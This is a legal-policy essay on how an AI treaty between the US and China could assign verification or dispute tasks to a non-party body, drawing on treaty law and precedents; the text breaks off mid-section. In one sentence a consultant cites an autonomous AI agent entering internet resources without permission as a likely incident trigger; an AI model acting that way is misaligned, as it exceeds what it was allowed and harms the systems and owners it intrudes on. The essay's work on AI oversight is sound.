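# How an international AI agreement can use an existing body that has not signed it

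## Why states give treaty tasks to bodies that have not signed

States often give part of the work of running an agreement to an organisation that has not signed it. In 2006 the United States and Canada settled a long dispute over softwood lumber and agreed that either government could take later disputes to the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA), a private institution that had not signed the agreement and mainly runs arbitrations between companies. Opinio Juris' *Dispute Resolution of Softwood Lumber Disputes*, a legal blog post from the agreement's first six months, called it "quite unusual" for two governments to use such an institution for disputes of this size.

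The same arrangement could serve an agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China began a formal dialogue on AI risks in 2026. If they ever agree on limits, someone will have to check that both sides comply and handle the disputes that follow. An existing organisation is one candidate.

### Signatories, parties and outside bodies

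Signing a treaty and being bound by it are usually separate steps. By signing, a state fixes the text and shows that it intends to go further. It becomes a party once it has consented to be bound, most often by ratifying, and the treaty is in force for it. Negotiators can also agree that signature alone is enough to show consent. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 but have not ratified it, so they are signatories but not parties. The phrase "has not signed" is therefore a little imprecise when applied to a body, since what matters is that the body is not a party.

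Treaty lawyers use the term third organisation for an intergovernmental organisation that is not a party to a given treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material around the world, is a third organisation in relation to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) is not a third organisation, because governments neither founded it nor belong to it. The wider term outside body includes both, because it covers any existing organisation, public or private, that has a task under an agreement it is not a party to. Many outside bodies cannot join, because most treaties admit only states, or states and a few kinds of intergovernmental organisation.

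A treaty binds only those who consent to it. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets this rule for states, and a companion convention of 1986 extends it to international organisations. So if two governments write in a treaty that the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) "shall" administer their disputes, that sentence alone does not oblige the LCIA to do so.

A treaty can give a task to a body that has not signed it because the arrangement rests on two promises, only one of which is in the treaty. The parties promise each other that they will use the body and accept the consequences, for instance by admitting its inspectors or carrying out an award. The body accepts the task by making its own promise separately, under its own rules. The LCIA comes close to accepting in advance by publishing arbitration rules and offering its services to those whose agreements refer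 to them. The IAEA concludes a safeguards agreement with the state it will inspect. Without the body's acceptance, the parties still owe each other whatever they promised, but there is no one to do the work.

### Three kinds of task

Verification means gathering and assessing evidence of whether a party is keeping its commitments. Under the NPT, the IAEA does this for states without nuclear weapons. It uses accounting, monitoring and inspection, together called safeguards, to check that nuclear material is not diverted.

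Appointing an arbitrator or technical expert is a much smaller job. When two parties cannot agree on a person, or one of them stalls, an appointing authority chooses for them. Many investment treaties give this role to the President of the International Court of Justice.

An administering institution receives the filings in a dispute, arranges appointments and collects the fees, but it does not decide the case. The LCIA administered the lumber disputes, which arbitrators decided.

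These tasks make very different demands on a body. An appointing authority may have to act only once during an agreement, or never, and needs little more than a good list of names and a reputation for fairness. An inspectorate needs trained people, instruments and access to guarded sites for as long as the agreement lasts. A body that suits one task may be unfit for another, and drafters can divide the tasks among several bodies.

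### What the parties gain and what they give up

The most obvious gain from using an existing body is speed. The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention chose to found a new inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. States began signing the convention in January 1993, but the organisation opened only when the convention took effect in 1997. The IAEA, by contrast, had existed for eleven years when the NPT opened for signature in 1968. Four years is a long delay in AI, where the models that negotiators had in mind would be obsolete before inspections began.

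An existing body also brings staff who know the work and a record that both sides can study before they commit. That record is much of what people mean by neutrality. Opinio Juris took the lumber clause as a sign that governments now trusted private arbitration institutions with disputes worth billions of dollars and did not trust the existing international tribunals. A single clause is weak evidence for so broad a claim, but a comparison with the two countries' previous lumber agreement, from 1996, gives it some support. Under that agreement, they had to assemble a panel for each dispute from lists of arbitrators kept under the World Trade Organization and the North American Free Trade Agreement, and the LCIA had no role. Ten years later, the same two governments preferred to have an institution run the process.

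Using an existing body also spares states from negotiating a treaty to create a new one. This matters more in 2026 than it would have a generation ago. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February without a successor, and the NPT's review conference ended without an agreed outcome document. According to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), rebuilding the old treaty-based approach is unlikely to work in a world of three nuclear "peers". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) likewise found little interest among the great powers in new arms control agreements.

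Using an existing inspectorate spares the parties only the negotiation over a new organisation. They still have to agree on what it should inspect, and the reluctance to make new agreements affects that negotiation just as much. The agreement need not be a treaty, however. The IAEA monitored the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which was a set of political commitments that no government signed.

The drawback of using an outside body is that the parties to an agreement have less control over it. They do not set its budget or choose its members, and they cannot rewrite its mandate by themselves. The IAEA's statute concerns atomic energy, and its Board of Governors has 35 seats, so two countries that wanted it to do something new would have to persuade many others. A private institution such as the LCIA has no member governments to persuade, but the LCIA revises its rules when it sees fit.

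Budgets are the clearest example in AI. An agreement that relied on CAISSI, the main US federal agency that tests advanced models, would depend on what the US government chose to spend on it, and China would have no say. *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a column by Lee and Hedlin on the US–China incident channel, gives the budget of CAISSI, which is part of the Commerce Department, as $15 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost $90 million, although US developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China has no single equivalent, and several ministries and agencies share the oversight of AI.

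CAISI would also not be neutral, since it is part of one of the two governments, and the British institute belongs to a close US ally. For lumber, one institution was both competent and independent of the parties. In AI, the public bodies with experience of testing models belong to particular states, while the international inspectorates that both powers already accept were developed for other technologies. This weakens the case for using an existing body for AI, at least for verification. It matters much less for appointing an arbitrator or administering a dispute, because the institution needs to know little about AI to do either.

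### What there would be to inspect

An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. Such files are poorly suited to arms control agreements because anyone who holds a copy can make another. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express in September 2026 that once a developer publishes a model's weights and others download them, the developer has only a limited ability to control or withdraw the copies. Proposals for limits therefore tend to apply to the stage before the weights exist.

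That stage is the training run, in which many specialised chips process a body of data and repeatedly adjust the weights. The size of a run can be measured by its total number of FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer. The European Union's AI Act already uses this measure, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros).

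Very large training runs need very large numbers of chips, which need halls, cooling and a heavy supply of electricity. An inspector checking a limit on training can find and visit these sites. As a rough estimate, suppose that one chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and that a run uses 40% of this capacity in practice. A data centre with 100,000 such chips then performs 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second and reaches 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take nearly eight years.

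Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, drafted a full agreement on this basis. A coalition led by the United States and China would cap the amount of computation used to train AI, measured in FLOP, and track AI chips to check compliance. Verification is a key part of their design because the parties do not trust one another.

Counting chips does not show who is using them. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, and the new rules cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A verifier would face the same problem as those rules address, because the company that trains a model may be in a different country from the chips it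 uses. According to War on the Rocks, cheating is also hard to detect because AI is a general-purpose technology with civilian and military uses, which also makes states reluctant to disclose what they can do.

Neither Chinese nor US law yet gives outside inspectors a right of access to AI training runs. Chinese regulators can examine training data and algorithms, Zhao told The Indian Express, but the rules do not provide for an independent evaluator to stay inside a laboratory while a model is being developed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the US developer Anthropic, has proposed placing evaluators inside laboratories in this way, with access like an employee's, but this remains a proposal. An agreement that sent an outside body to inspect a training run would therefore have to create the right of access itself.

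### US–China AI diplomacy in December 2026

So far the US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk and to warn each other. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reported that the US side proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could affect national security. President Trump received President Xi in Washington four days later.

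The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), sets out the results and includes a short passage on AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the main terms: a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Trump made clear that the dialogue was meant to restrain little. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was not looking to open up US technology to China.

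Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the US-China channel or what each side would tell the other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on a threshold for passing the news on. Lee and Hedlin observe that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress.

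Triolo also thought the channel would need dedicated technical staff, who might work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulators. This is the closest the public discussion of the channel comes to using an existing body, but these would be national institutions that handle messages and do not inspect anything. War on the Rocks classes the September arrangements as confidence-building measures, a voluntary and non-binding category that includes the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, and notes that they have no mechanism for verification or enforcement.

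US and Chinese statements became broader in November. Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day, Trump announced in Washington that the two countries would draw up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no detail on what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

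Bessent described another understanding that day, that no major military operation should begin on an AI system's decision without human involvement. It is the most specific commitment from the talks and one of the hardest to check from outside, since the evidence would be inside each side's military command. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither government had explained how it would work in practice.

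None of the US–China arrangements announced by early December 2026 names a verifier. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, a binding treaty, leaves follow-up to a conference of its parties and oversight to institutions within each party, rather than to an outside body. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) examines how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into checkable claims, but cautions that the available methods vary in maturity.

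The next occasion is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump said Xi would attend. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an investors' page that cites the South China Morning Post, lists AI regulation among the subjects for their meeting there.

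## Checking the body's powers and obtaining its consent

Before negotiators rely on a provision that names an outside body, they need to know whether the body may lawfully do the work and whether it has agreed to. It makes sense to check the powers first, because an organisation that plainly exceeds its powers when it accepts a task may later be able to disown the acceptance.

### What an organisation may do

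Unlike a government, which can make agreements on almost any subject, an international organisation can act only within the functions its members gave it. Lawyers call this limit the principle of speciality. The leading case began in 1993, when the assembly of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked the International Court of Justice whether, given the effects on health and the environment, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach international law. The WHO wanted an advisory opinion, a formal but non-binding answer. A UN agency such as the WHO may request one only on legal questions within the scope of its activities.

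In July 1996 the court voted eleven to three not to answer. It accepted that the WHO could study the health effects of nuclear weapons and help countries prepare for those effects. But the effects are the same whether or not using the weapons is legal, so the court found that legality was outside the WHO's functions. It also reasoned that the UN system leaves questions about the use of force and arms control to the UN itself. On the same day, it gave the UN General Assembly an opinion on a very similar question.

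The specific task therefore has to serve the organisation's function, not just relate to its field. The WHO could probably advise governments on detecting an outbreak engineered with the help of an AI model. Counting the chips in a data centre would be much harder to defend as health work, even if the aim was to prevent such outbreaks.

An organisation also has some powers that its constitution does not spell out. In September 1948, assassins in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN Charter did not say whether the UN could claim compensation when someone harmed its staff, so the General Assembly asked the World Court. In its 1949 opinion, *Reparation for Injuries*, the court held that the UN could. The court reasoned that the UN had to send people on dangerous missions, and that they could not act independently if only their own governments could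 protect them. The UN's power to claim compensation was therefore "essential to the performance of its duties".

Lawyers disagree about how far this doctrine of implied powers extends. Judge Green Hackworth, who dissented in part from the 1949 opinion, thought an organisation had only the implied powers it needed to use those its constitution expressly granted. The majority inferred powers more broadly, from the UN's duties as a whole. In 1962 the court went further and presumed that UN action suited to one of the UN's stated purposes was within its powers. In 1996 the court cited the 1949 opinion but still rejected the WHO's request. The opinions are consistent if implied powers give an organisation the means to do its existing job but do not give it a new one.

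On that reading, the IAEA could hire AI specialists to examine the software that runs a nuclear plant. Checking compliance with a cap on the computation used to train AI models seems to be a new function. A joint request from the United States and China would not by itself settle whether the IAEA could take it on, even though the IAEA's statute lets it apply safeguards to other arrangements at the parties' request.

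The search for a power should go beyond the body's constitution. Under the 1986 convention on treaties with international organisations, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), an organisation's rules also include its decisions, resolutions and established practice. A record of similar work, done without protest from the members, is therefore useful evidence of a power, but a single vote is not. In 1996 the WHO's supporters argued that the assembly's resolution showed the question was within its powers, and the court rejected this argument. Bulgaria took a stricter view of practice when it joined the 1986 convention, declaring that a practice counts as established only once all the organisation's members have recognised it.

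If the body lacks the necessary power, the drafter can narrow the task, choose another body or try to have the body's constitution amended. The French jurist Paul Reuter discussed amendment in *Question of treaties concluded between States and international organizations*, a 1972 paper of the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for drafting rules of international law. He thought amendment was the correct way to give an organisation a function that its constitution did not provide for, but so laborious that apparently nobody had ever done it. He considered asking for the organisation's consent less correct but more practical.

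Consent can give an organisation a function that its constitution merely omits, but not one in a different field. The International Law Commission debated this limit when its draft allowed an organisation to accept a treaty duty only "in the sphere of its activities". According to the commission's *Summary record of the 1703rd meeting* (1982), Stephen McCaffrey, the US member, thought the phrase unnecessary because an organisation that accepted a duty outside its field would so clearly exceed its powers that its consent would be invalid anyway. Abdul Koroma of Sierra Leone wanted to keep the phrase as a safeguard. The commission dropped it, reasoning that an organisation's competence is always restricted to a particular sphere.

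Smaller irregularities do not invalidate an organisation's consent. Under Article 46 of the 1986 convention, it can rely on a breach of its own treaty-making rules to invalidate its consent only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance. In its commentary on the draft, the International Law Commission (1982) added that states dealing with an organisation they belong to ought to know its rules, since their representatives help to make its main decisions. The article's final wording is different, but the point is still relevant to the United States and China, which both belong to the IAEA. They would struggle to argue that they did not know about a defect in the agency's consent.

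### Lending EU institutions to a separate treaty

The most detailed judicial test for using an institution that has not signed the agreement comes from the European Union. In February 2012 the 17 countries then using the euro signed a treaty, separate from EU law, to create the European Stability Mechanism, a fund that lends to members in financial trouble. Under the treaty, the European Commission, together with the European Central Bank, would assess loan requests, negotiate the conditions and monitor whether borrowers kept to them. Both are EU institutions, and neither was a party to the treaty.

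Thomas Pringle, a member of the Irish parliament, challenged the arrangement in the Irish courts, which referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. In November 2012 the court upheld the arrangement. It ruled that EU members may give EU institutions tasks outside the EU framework if the EU does not have sole power to act on the subject and the tasks "do not alter the essential character of the powers" that the EU treaties give those institutions.

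The tasks were permissible for two main reasons. The Commission and the bank took no decisions of their own under the new treaty, and their actions committed only the fund. The work also resembled what they already did, since the Commission exists to promote the EU's general interest and could ensure that loan conditions respected EU law.

"Essential character" is a vague standard, and the court did not say how much decision-making power would have been too much. It also did not require every EU member's consent, although all 27 governments had authorised the euro countries in June 2011 to ask for the institutions' help. Drafters elsewhere would be wise to seek a similar authorisation, because members outside the new agreement still pay for the institution's staff and are the most likely to complain.

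*Pringle* is a ruling on EU law and does not govern the WHO or the IAEA, but it is still a good guide to design. Gathering and reporting facts is easier to reconcile with an outside body's constitution than deciding whether a party has broken the agreement. In an AI agreement, an inspectorate could estimate the FLOP used in a training run and let the parties decide whether the run breached the cap. An outside body also stays subject to its own law while it does the work. The EU court confirmed this in 2016, holding that the Commission had to respect EU fundamental rights even when acting for the fund.

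### When a treaty task binds an organisation

Suppose an AI treaty requires an inspectorate to visit every large data centre twice a year and allows it to enter without notice. Articles 34 to 37 of the 1986 convention treat the duty to visit differently from the right to enter without notice, although under Article 34 neither can arise without the inspectorate's consent.

Under Article 35, an organisation takes on a duty when the parties intend the treaty provision to create that duty and the organisation expressly accepts it in writing. The parties' intention matters because many provisions only describe what the parties hope an organisation will do. The organisation's own rules determine how it accepts, including which of its organs must approve.

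Under Article 36, an organisation gains a right only if the parties intend to give it and the organisation assents, though not necessarily in writing. The law presumes that a state assents to a right unless it indicates otherwise, but the International Law Commission refused to extend this presumption to organisations because their capacity is limited. The Commission also noted that an organisation's "rights" are usually functions, which it may have a duty to its members to perform. An inspectorate with a right to enter data centres, for example, could hardly treat entry as optional.

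Article 37 governs the withdrawal of a task. The parties cannot cancel or change the organisation's duty without its consent, unless they and the organisation agreed otherwise. The commission conceded that this might look surprising, since the organisation is only losing a burden. It explained that an accepted duty works like a second treaty, a "collateral agreement" between the parties and the organisation, which neither side can alter alone. The parties can revoke a right by themselves, however, unless it is established that they meant it to be revocable only with the organisation's consent.

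The commission recognised that these rules are hard to combine when one provision creates both a duty and a right, as an inspection clause nearly always does. The parties to the imaginary AI treaty could cancel the body's right to enter data centres but leave it with the duty to visit them. Since Article 37 lets them agree otherwise, the simplest solution is to write a single rule for ending the duty and the right together.

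### How much weight the 1986 rules carry

The 1986 convention is not in force because it needs 35 states to ratify or accede to it (join without having signed), and by October 2026 it had 34. That count includes Brazil, whose Congress approved the text in late 2022, as recorded in the Senado Federal's *Projeto de Decreto Legislativo n° 924, de 2021* (2021). Some registers are out of date. An edition of the United Nations' *Convention de Vienne sur le droit des traités entre États et organisations* lists Brazil only as a signatory and counts 33 states, as does the Brazilian entry in the Dutch government's database, Verdragenbank's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties between States and International Organizations*. Twelve organisations have also joined, including the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but only states count towards the 35.

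The convention would enter into force thirty days after one more ratification. Its entry into force would change little for a US–China agreement, because the United States has signed but not ratified it and China has done neither.

The 1986 convention applies only to treaties that have at least one international organisation as a party. The 1969 convention covers treaties between states, but its rules on non-parties mention only states. Neither convention therefore governs how the IAEA accepts a task given to it by a treaty between two governments. The International Law Commission acknowledged this gap in a footnote to its 1982 commentary and added that such treaties are common. A separate agreement between the governments and the organisation does meet the 1986 convention's definition of a treaty, which is one reason to make such an agreement.

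That leaves customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Its basic rule of consent is well established. Schweisfurth (1985), in *International Treaties and Third States*, described the rule for states as a Roman law principle now accepted worldwide, although he found the old maxim misleading because many treaties do affect outsiders in practice. The commission saw no difficulty in applying the rule to organisations. The World Court drew on the commission's draft articles on organisations in 1980, six years before the convention existed, when it advised that the WHO and Egypt had to consult each other and give reasonable notice before the WHO moved its regional office out of Alexandria.

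The more detailed rules are less certain. Article 35 requires written acceptance of a duty, but according to Reuter's report for the International Law Commission, the World Bank told governments in the late 1960s that organisations frequently accept treaty functions by implication. That practice makes it hard to call the written requirement customary. A drafter can safely treat Article 34 as law and Article 35 as the standard to meet in any case. It is better to write out the terms for revocation than to rely on Article 37.

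### Private bodies

The 1986 rules do not apply to a private association, company or charity. A private body's powers come from its own statutes and the national law under which it exists, and its promise to do the work will usually be a contract. States have nevertheless written private bodies into important treaties.

The Ramsar Convention on wetlands, which 18 countries agreed in Iran in 1971, gave its secretariat work to the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). IUCN is an association under Swiss law whose members include governments, public agencies and campaign groups. Under Article 8 of the convention, IUCN "shall perform the continuing bureau duties" until two-thirds of all the parties appoint another organisation or a government. These include helping to convene conferences, keeping the list of protected wetlands and passing on news of changes to them.

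IUCN, though not a party, took on the work and still hosts the secretariat. In 2012, after a long debate, the parties decided not to move the secretariat to the UN Environment Programme. The arrangement has lasted for half a century, which is good evidence that a willing private body can serve a treaty reliably. It is weaker evidence that such a body could carry out inspections, since the Ramsar duties are mostly clerical and governments have little reason to obstruct them. Article 8 sets out how the parties can replace IUCN but makes no provision for IUCN to resign, and the original convention had no budget for the work.

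The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), another Swiss association, has far more delicate tasks under the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 126 of the Third Convention gives its delegates the same right to visit prisoners of war as the representatives of a protecting power, a neutral state that looks after the interests of one side in a war. The state holding the prisoners must approve the delegates. Under Article 123 of the same convention, the ICRC is to propose a central agency for information on prisoners "if it deems necessary". Article 3, common to all four conventions, lets an impartial humanitarian body such as the ICRC offer its services in a civil war.

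Most of these provisions require states to open the camps but only permit the ICRC to visit. This avoids most of the difficulty over consent, because a government that shuts the delegates out breaks its promise to the other governments whether or not the ICRC promised anything. The ICRC did accept its role, however. The statutes of the Red Cross movement include among the ICRC's functions the tasks that the Geneva Conventions give it, and the states party to those conventions vote at the conference that adopts the statutes.

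An AI agreement could follow the same pattern with a private testing organisation. But the ICRC had been visiting prisoners for decades before 1949, so governments already knew how it behaved. No private AI evaluator has a comparable record with both the US and Chinese governments.

A private body must also obey the government of the country where it is based. A US company that tests models would have to follow US export controls and sanctions, whatever it had promised China. The drafter should therefore read the law of the body's home country as closely as the body's own statutes, and the contract should name its governing law and the tribunal that will hear disputes.

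### Forms of acceptance

Organisations have accepted treaty tasks in ways ranging from a formal treaty to simply starting work. In 1953 governments asked the Permanent Central Opium Board, which supervised the drug trade, whether it would take on functions under a planned treaty. Reuter's report for the International Law Commission found that such consultation was not the general rule. Organisations usually sponsored the treaties that gave them new work, so everyone took their agreement for granted. The World Bank signed the 1965 convention on investment disputes, which it had sponsored, without becoming a party to it. The IAEA took on several functions under a 1963 convention on liability for nuclear damage without signing anything. It acted more formally in August 2015, when its board authorised monitoring of the Iran nuclear deal.

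A US–China agreement on AI would probably not have this advantage, because the two governments would negotiate it between themselves. The Universal Postal Union insisted in its comments to the commission that a treaty does not concern an organisation unless the organisation's own rules link the two.

The form of acceptance matters most if the body later stops work and the parties want to show that it had promised to continue.

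| Form | What it proves | If the body later stops |
|---|---|---|
| Decision of the governing board | The organ with authority approved the task | Good evidence of power, but the board may be free to reverse a decision that promised the parties nothing |
| Exchange of letters | The body made a written promise to the parties | The parties can rely on it if the letters show an intention to be bound and the signatory had authority; short letters often omit notice and handover |
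| Separate agreement | The body and the parties accepted the same terms | The parties can compare its conduct with the text, including any notice period |
| Performance alone | The body knew of the task and was willing to do it for a time | Little evidence of any promise to continue |

Under the 1986 convention, a treaty can consist of two or more related documents, and an exchange of letters can bind an organisation if both sides intend it to. The usual weakness is that the official who signs lacks the authority to do so, in which case the signature has no legal effect unless the organisation later confirms it.

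Carrying out the treaty can repair that weakness. The International Law Commission gave the example of a secretariat head who signs a treaty that creates a debt, without the assembly approval that the organisation's rules require. If the assembly then votes money to carry out the treaty, the organisation will normally lose the right to call it invalid. The conduct has to come from the organ that should have approved the treaty, so inspections of a data centre on the director's orders do not prove that the board has agreed.

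Consent given in advance can also be challenged. In 1982 Nikolai Ushakov, the Soviet member of the International Law Commission, argued that a third party's consent to a treaty duty had to be express, written and specific, and could not be given before the treaty existed, according to the commission's record. Ushakov was speaking about states, and other members disagreed. But an organisation that regretted a general offer of help could make the same argument, so it is prudent to have the organisation accept the final text.

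For a long and demanding task such as inspection, a board decision followed by a separate agreement works best. The decision proves that the organisation had the power to commit itself, and the agreement proves what it promised. Reuter observed that a three-way treaty between two states and an organisation can usually be split into one treaty between the states and another in which the organisation accepts its role. The split also lets the states revise their own limits without renegotiating the organisation's terms. For a one-off appointment of an arbitrator, a letter is normally enough.

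The separate agreement should have a withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the 1986 convention, a party can leave a treaty that lacks one only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Without a clause, an organisation that wanted to stop inspecting could argue for years about whether it had that right.

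### Checklist

1. Write down the exact task and find the article, decision or settled practice that allows the body to do it.
2. If the body would rely on an implied power, name the existing function that the task serves.
3. Leave decisions about breach to the parties where possible, and ask the body only for facts.
4. Find out which organ can commit the body, and obtain that organ's approval and the legal adviser's view in writing.
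5. If the body is private, check its statutes, the law of the country where it is based and the law that will govern its contract.
6. Mark each provision about the body as a duty or a right, and provide for how both end.
7. Have the body accept the final text in writing, and delay the start of any obligation that depends on its work until it has done so.

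## Wording the duty: "shall", "shall endeavour", "request" and "may"

Once a body has the power to do a task and seems willing, the drafter has to put the task into words. One draft of an AI treaty might read "The Parties shall use best endeavours to ensure that the Inspectorate counts the chips in every declared data centre", and another "The Inspectorate shall endeavour to count the chips in every declared data centre." Both are about trying, but the first is a promise between two governments, while the second is an attempt to make one on behalf of the Inspectorate, which is not a party to the treaty.

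### Who owes what to whom

When the parties promise best endeavours, each government owes the other a serious attempt to obtain the inspectorate's services. If China left the inspectorate's letters unanswered for a year, the United States could complain through whatever dispute procedure the treaty provides. The inspectorate could not complain, because nobody promised it anything. It remains free to refuse the work, and if it does, a government that made a serious attempt is not in breach.

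When the text says that the inspectorate itself "shall endeavour" to count the chips, nobody has a duty to count them until the inspectorate accepts the task. After that, it owes the parties a serious attempt, and they can complain if it has no good reason for not sending inspectors. But they may have nowhere to take the complaint, because a treaty's dispute clause normally covers only disputes between the parties, the International Court of Justice hears contentious cases only between states, and many international organisations have immunity in national courts. The separate agreement with the inspectorate therefore needs its own arbitration clause.

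A sentence addressed to the body also implies that each government will let the inspectors in. A tribunal would have to infer that duty, so it is safer to state it explicitly ("Each Party shall admit the inspectors").

The *Softwood Lumber Agreement* (2006) commits the two governments to make "best efforts" to add rules exempting some Canadian regions from the export limits within 18 months. It also provides that the London Court of International Arbitration (LCIA) "shall endeavour" to nominate a tribunal's chair within 20 days. If the governments missed their deadline, one might have a claim against the other, but a late nomination by the LCIA would not give either government such a claim.

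### Conduct and result

Lawyers call a promise to try an obligation of conduct, which a tribunal judges by the effort made. A duty to use best endeavours to involve the IAEA is one example. An obligation of result depends on the outcome, so a government that must send the IAEA a letter by 1 March and sends nothing has broken its duty, even if its officials were busy.

The usual statement of the standard comes from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS). Governments sponsor companies that explore the deep seabed for minerals, and the law of the sea convention gives each sponsor a "responsibility to ensure" that its company follows the rules. In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the chamber advised that a government does not break the convention every time its company does,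 and described the duty as one "to deploy adequate means, to exercise best possible efforts, to do the utmost".

So the word "ensure" does not necessarily promise a result. The chamber treated it as a middle course between blaming a government for everything its companies do, which would be unreasonable, and blaming it for nothing, which would be unsatisfactory. The same reasoning suits an outside body, but a tribunal would probably expect less of governments there, because a sponsoring government can pass laws that bind its companies, whereas no government can legislate for the IAEA.

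The International Court of Justice (ICJ) discussed the distinction between obligations of conduct and obligations of result in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The court explained that a state breaks an obligation of conduct if it "fails to use all means at its disposal" to reach the objective, but does not break it if it uses those means and still falls short. The court stressed that obligations of conduct are as binding as obligations of result.

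The court also found that one treaty can contain both obligations of result and obligations of conduct. Under the Paris Agreement, each party must prepare and submit a national climate plan, which is an obligation of result. Each must then take domestic measures aimed at achieving the plan, which is an obligation of conduct. The court added that a party cannot meet the first duty with an empty document. By the same logic, a government required to send an inspectorate a request would gain little by attaching conditions that no inspectorate could accept.

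Neither opinion settles how much effort is enough. The more plausible reading is that a government must take reasonable measures, because no government could prove that it had tried everything. ITLOS wrote of measures that are "reasonably appropriate", and the ICJ of measures "reasonably capable" of achieving a plan. But "all means at its disposal" and "do the utmost", read literally, would require a government to try everything, however burdensome. This leaves plenty of room for argument, so drafters have good reason to list the minimum steps they expect.

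### What a tribunal would look for

A tribunal would begin with the steps each government took. In the climate opinion, the ICJ mentioned legislation, administrative procedures and enforcement. For a duty to secure an outside body's help, the equivalents would be a written request, negotiators with authority to agree, prompt comments on drafts and support in the body's meetings. A government's influence also matters, because the ICJ, recalling its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, said that diligence depends partly on a state's capacity to affect events. The United States and China both sit on the IAEA's board, and either would have very little defence if it voted there against an agreement it had promised to seek.

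When Guyana and Suriname disputed their maritime boundary, the law of the sea convention required them to "make every effort" to reach provisional arrangements until they settled the boundary. In 2000 Guyana let an oil company prepare to drill in the disputed waters, and Suriname sent naval vessels to order the rig away. A tribunal ruled in 2007 that both countries had broken the duty, according to a press release from the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case. Guyana should have approached Suriname about the drilling much earlier, and Suriname should have tried to talk before it threatened force. The tribunal could find these breaches without deciding what arrangement the two countries should have reached.

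Good faith is harder to measure. The ICJ treated the duty to cooperate under the climate treaties as an obligation of conduct, governed by good faith and applied according to the facts of each case. A tribunal would be suspicious of a government that refused to discuss any draft but its own, or that reopened settled points whenever agreement was close.

A rich state also has to do more than a poor one. The ICJ accepted that a lack of resources can excuse a failure to act, but neither the United States nor China could easily claim that it lacked the money for an inspectorate.

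The standard also rises with the danger. ITLOS expected more care over mining the seabed than over prospecting, and the ICJ called the standard for climate measures "stringent" because the threat is serious. A tribunal might reason the same way about frontier AI, but this is only an inference, since both opinions concern environmental protection and neither is formally binding.

### A promise to negotiate with the body

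Since a body usually accepts a large task through a separate agreement, the parties often promise to negotiate one. This promise requires them to negotiate seriously, but not to reach an agreement. In 1931 the ICJ's predecessor advised that Lithuania, which had undertaken to negotiate with Poland, did not have to agree to reopen a railway line between them. An agreement with an outside body also depends on the body itself, which has not promised to negotiate.

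The United States and Russia made a promise of this kind in 2000, when each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons programme. Article VII of the original *Agreement Concerning the Management and Disposition of Plutonium* required each to begin consultations with the IAEA "at an early date" and to take "all other necessary steps to conclude appropriate agreements" with it, so that the agency could start verification by a fixed stage in the disposal process. For plutonium sent straight to a fuel plant, that stage was its arrival there.

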